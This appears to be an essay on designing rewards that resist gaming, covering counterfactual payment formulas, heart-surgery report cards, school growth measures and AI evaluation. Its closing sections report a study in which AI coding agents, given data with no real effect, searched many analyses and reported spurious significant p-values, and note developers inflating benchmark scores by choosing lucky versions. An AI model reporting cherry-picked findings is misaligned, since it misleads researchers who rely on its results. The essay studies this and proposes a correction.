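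## Reward formulas that remove the gain from selection, and their limits

In *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023) work out a reward that providers cannot raise by choosing easy cases. In their model, a provider such as a hospital knows how each kind of person is likely to do with and without treatment, and treats whichever people bring it the largest reward. A payer sets the reward and wants the largest total gain compared with treating nobody. They call the difference between the largest total gain the provider could have achieved and the total gain it achieves by pursuing the reward "regret".

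Here is an example with three people and a provider that has room for all of them.

| Person | Chance of success with the programme | Chance without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If S is the group the provider treats, yᵢ is a person's result and mᵢ is that person's expected result without treatment, the three rewards are:

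average outcome = (1/|S|) Σ yᵢ

average gain = (1/|S|) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)

total gain = Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)

Economists call the average gain the "average treatment effect on the treated" and the total gain the "total treatment effect".

| Reward | Whom the provider treats | Total gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | A | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average gain | B | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Total gain | A, B and C | 0.65 | 0 |

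The average outcome doesn't account for what would have happened anyway, so the provider may pass over the people it could help most. It may even harm the people it treats. If a fourth person, D, had a 0.95 chance of success with the programme and 0.99 without it, the provider would treat only D. If outcomes have no limit, as when the payer measures them in dollars, the loss is unbounded because the people the provider passes over could end up arbitrarily badly off. With chances of success, the loss can't exceed one success per person.

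A provider paid for the average gain never profits from harming anyone, so at worst it fails to produce the benefit it could have. It still turns people away, because accepting C as well as B would lower the average gain from 0.40 to 0.30.

Paying for the total gain leads to no loss because its expected value is what the payer wants to maximise. This also holds when places are limited. With two places to fill, a provider paid for the total gain takes B and C, for a gain of 0.60, while one paid for the average outcome takes A and B, for a gain of 0.45. Paying for the total number of successes, as some states pay colleges for graduates, doesn't have the same effect, because a provider with room would still treat D.

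### What the payer would have to know

Under the total-gain formula, the provider would earn 0.15 if A succeeds and lose 0.85 if A fails. For B, it would earn 0.80 or lose 0.20. The payer therefore needs a good prediction of how each person would have done without the programme. Wang and colleagues suggest using clinical trials or records of untreated people elsewhere. Making this prediction is easier because the payer doesn't have to estimate how well the treatment works, but it can still be expensive, as the job training experiment showed. The adjusted targets in job training were a cheaper, cruder attempt to account for who enrolled.

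If a payer predicted a provider's results from the outcomes of the people it turned away, the provider could turn away those with the worst prospects. That would lower the prediction and make the provider's own results look better.

The provider will also usually know more than the payer. If the payer can't tell A, B and C apart, it might predict their average, 0.45, for each. The provider would then expect to earn 0.45 from A, 0.15 from B and 0.05 from C. It would still treat all three if it had room, but with only one place it would take A, for a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.40. Wang and colleagues prove that the average loss per person is at most twice the average gap between the payer's prediction and the provider's.

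That loss can be large enough to make rewarding the total gain worse than rewarding the average outcome. One simulation of providers used data on 7,264 stroke patients from a trial that compared heparin plus aspirin with aspirin alone. It treated the estimates of a fitted statistical model as the truth, and by those estimates 1,360 patients would benefit from heparin. A fully informed payer who rewarded the total gain improved the average outcome by 0.025 points on a scale from −4 to 3. When the payer knew nothing about individual patients, the provider gave heparin to 48% of them and the average outcome fell by 0.049. When the payer knew their age and sex, it fell by 0.064. Rewarding the average outcome did less harm than either, because the provider then treated almost nobody. The sizes of these effects depend on the fitted model, but the example shows that adjusting for a few more characteristics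 does not always help.

The model also counts the provider's costs only as limits on whom the provider can treat, so this formula may not protect people who are expensive to help. The provider must also be able to tell who will gain, which caseworkers in the studies of job training could not do well.

Applicants' chances are fixed in this model too. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who can respond to a published admission rule by working to improve. A college that maximises the average result of the people it admits may then face a trade-off, because the rule that picks the strongest applicants may not be the one that most encourages them to improve.

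Another problem with totals is that they favor larger hospitals if the payer publishes a ranking. Two equally good hospitals, one with 3,000 possible patients and one with 300, each with equal numbers of people like A, B and C, have total gains of 650 and 65. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of possible patients and reweight the results so that each kind of patient counts equally at every hospital. This doesn't bring back the incentive to select, because refusing a patient doesn't reduce the number of possible patients. But the payer now needs to know who those possible patients are.

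### Heart surgery report cards

New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries, and tried to make them fair by adjusting for how ill each hospital's patients were. New York published the rates for hospitals from December 1990 and for surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) explains why surgeons could still benefit from avoiding sick patients. A surgeon can see how severe a patient's diabetes is, while the records may show only that the patient has it. Weak surgeons may do nearly as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by choosing those patients. Even if the risk adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can harm a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals help it.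 A cautious surgeon therefore has a reason to avoid patients whose results are hard to predict. That reason would remain under the total-gain formula, since Wang and colleagues assume that providers don't mind risk.

Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. The researchers compared older Americans' hospital records in the two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness mainly by the cost of a patient's hospital care in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 2.4% to 5.3% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Heart-attack patients did not, so the population as a whole had probably not become healthier.

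They then followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. A patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. The whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before, while the rate for sicker patients stayed about the same.

The extra operations did not measurably benefit the healthier patients. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. Hospital spending also rose, and Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

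It is less clear that surgeons caused this harm by refusing sick patients, because those patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before. But they were 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points less likely to have an angioplasty, which widens the artery with a balloon, and hospitals were slower to start intensive treatment. Either change might explain part of the harm. The report cards also had a benefit, because sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Only two states published such reports, so some other change in New York or Pennsylvania could have affected all these estimates.

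Earlier studies had found large falls in deaths after bypass surgery in New York. They counted only people who had the operation, so healthier patients could account for some of the improvement.

### Growth measures and the starting score

A growth measure replaces the counterfactual outcome with the person's own earlier result. If a primary school's rating depends on how much its pupils improve between the ages of seven and eleven, the school gains nothing by attracting children who already score well. But lowering the average score at seven by a point now helps the school as much as raising the average at eleven by a point. If a class averages 40 points at seven and 60 at eleven, its growth is 20. Marking five points more harshly at seven raises that growth to 25, though no child has learned more. Teachers could lower the earlier score without cheating if they tested early in the year,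 skipped the practice paper and marked doubtful answers wrong. Job training centres that had to improve every year had a similar reason to start low.

One way to look for this is to compare two kinds of school in England. Some children stay at one primary school until eleven, while others move at seven from an infant school to a junior school. A primary school rated on growth to eleven benefits from low marks at seven, but an infant school benefits from high ones, because they are its final results. If primary schools gave lower marks at seven than infant schools gave similar children, that would suggest one kind of school was distorting its marks, although it wouldn't show which.

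An outside examiner could set the starting score, but this would mean another round of testing for young children. Even then, growth equals the school's effect only if the children would have learned nothing elsewhere, so it is fairer to compare their growth with that of similar children at other schools.

### Counting everyone the provider could have served

A payer can avoid predicting counterfactual outcomes by deciding in advance whose results count. In the example, the payer would reward the average result of A, B and C, whether or not the provider treated them. Treating only A gives an average of 0.47, treating only B gives 0.58, and treating all three gives 0.67. Ranking the provider's choices by this average gives the same order as ranking them by total gain.

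The heart-attack patients in the report card study are such a group, because heart attacks are emergencies and hospitals have little control over which patients arrive. Pennsylvania later published results for heart-attack patients as well as for surgery.

Rewarding a provider for outcomes among everyone with a condition requires the payer to follow people the provider never treated. It also makes the effect of the provider's own work harder to detect. In 1994, about 16% of older heart-attack patients had a bypass. If a better surgical team cut deaths after surgery by five percentage points, the death rate for all heart-attack patients would fall by only 0.8 points, from about 33%. In a hospital with 400 such patients a year, chance alone typically moves the rate by more than two points. The measure would also leave out most of the surgeons' work, because only about a quarter of older bypass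 patients had had a heart attack.

A college that recruits nationally has no obvious list of people it could have served. A state can still count everyone who enrols, including those who drop out or transfer. This removes the reward for pushing weak students out before graduation, but not for refusing them at admission.

### New tasks and versions named in advance

For AI systems, a tester can fix the counted group by writing new tasks and keeping them secret until the test. A model can't have memorised the answers, and its developer can't have trained it on those questions. But good tasks are expensive to write, and they become less useful as developers learn from the scores of successive versions. Outsiders can't check secret tasks for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. A new set may also be easier or harder than the old one, which makes progress from year to year hard to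 measure.

The tester can also require the developer to name, before the test, the version it will release. The score is then not inflated by picking the luckiest of several versions. However, the developer has to choose between its versions using its own tests, which may be less informative, and someone has to check that the released version is the one it named. A compromise is to use half of the votes or tasks to choose the version and the other half to score it. With 2,000 votes, the final score would be based on 1,000, and its random error would be about 40% larger than if all 2,000 were used.

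### Correcting for a search over analyses

AI agents that analyse data can try many analyses and report only one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. When there is no effect, an analysis chosen in advance should give a p-value of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time. An agent that tries several analyses and reports the most impressive result will report such a p-value more often.

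Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 18 November 2026) gave AI agents simulated data from an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let the agents choose the outcome, the people to include and the other details of the analysis. GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.05 or less in 98% of cases, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

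Fixing the analysis in advance would prevent this, but they point out that it would give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Splitting the data has a similar drawback. They propose instead to let the agent search and then measure how much its choice depended on the result.

They first draw many smaller random samples from the original data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They sort the samples into those with a p-value at least as low as the original and the rest. Then they restart the agent on samples of both kinds, with the original instructions, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If u is the original p-value, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of reruns that choose this analysis on the favourable samples and on the others, then

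corrected p-value = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

The correction doesn't change the p-value if the agent chooses the analysis equally often on both kinds of sample. The more the agent's choice depends on a favourable result, the higher the corrected p-value.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants to estimate how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected employment, and reported a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected value of 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of reruns, the upper limit for the corrected value was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed Gunsilius and colleagues' test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no such selection on these data, although it had reported many false findings in the simulation.

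The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's findings counted as significant in the simulated employment programme, with 240 reruns for each finding.

| True effect on employment | Agent's own p-value | Same analysis on new data | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 4–6% | 2% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 68% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 98% | 88% |

The correction removes nearly all the false findings, but it also misses some real effects that new data would have confirmed. With 640 reruns, the rate of false findings rose to 5.1%, about the intended rate. New data are the better check, but often none are available.

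Rerunning the agent also takes a lot of time. The minimum wage application required 3,000 reruns, and in some experiments an agent spent up to 157,000 times as long choosing an analysis as the computer spent running it. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets with no effect, the reruns produced no corrected value because the agent never chose its original analysis again.

An agent can instead correct its own p-value for the number of analyses it tried, and several agents did so without being asked. In the minimum wage application, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the reruns gave a p-value of 0.053. But its count varied from 6 to 194 between reruns, so the size of the correction depended heavily on which run the researcher saw.

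The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that it selects in much the same way on small samples as on the full data. It doesn't cover a researcher who sees a disappointing result and rewrites the instructions. It also requires observing the decision-maker make the same choice from a fresh start hundreds of times, which is possible with a coding agent but not with a surgeon or an admissions office.
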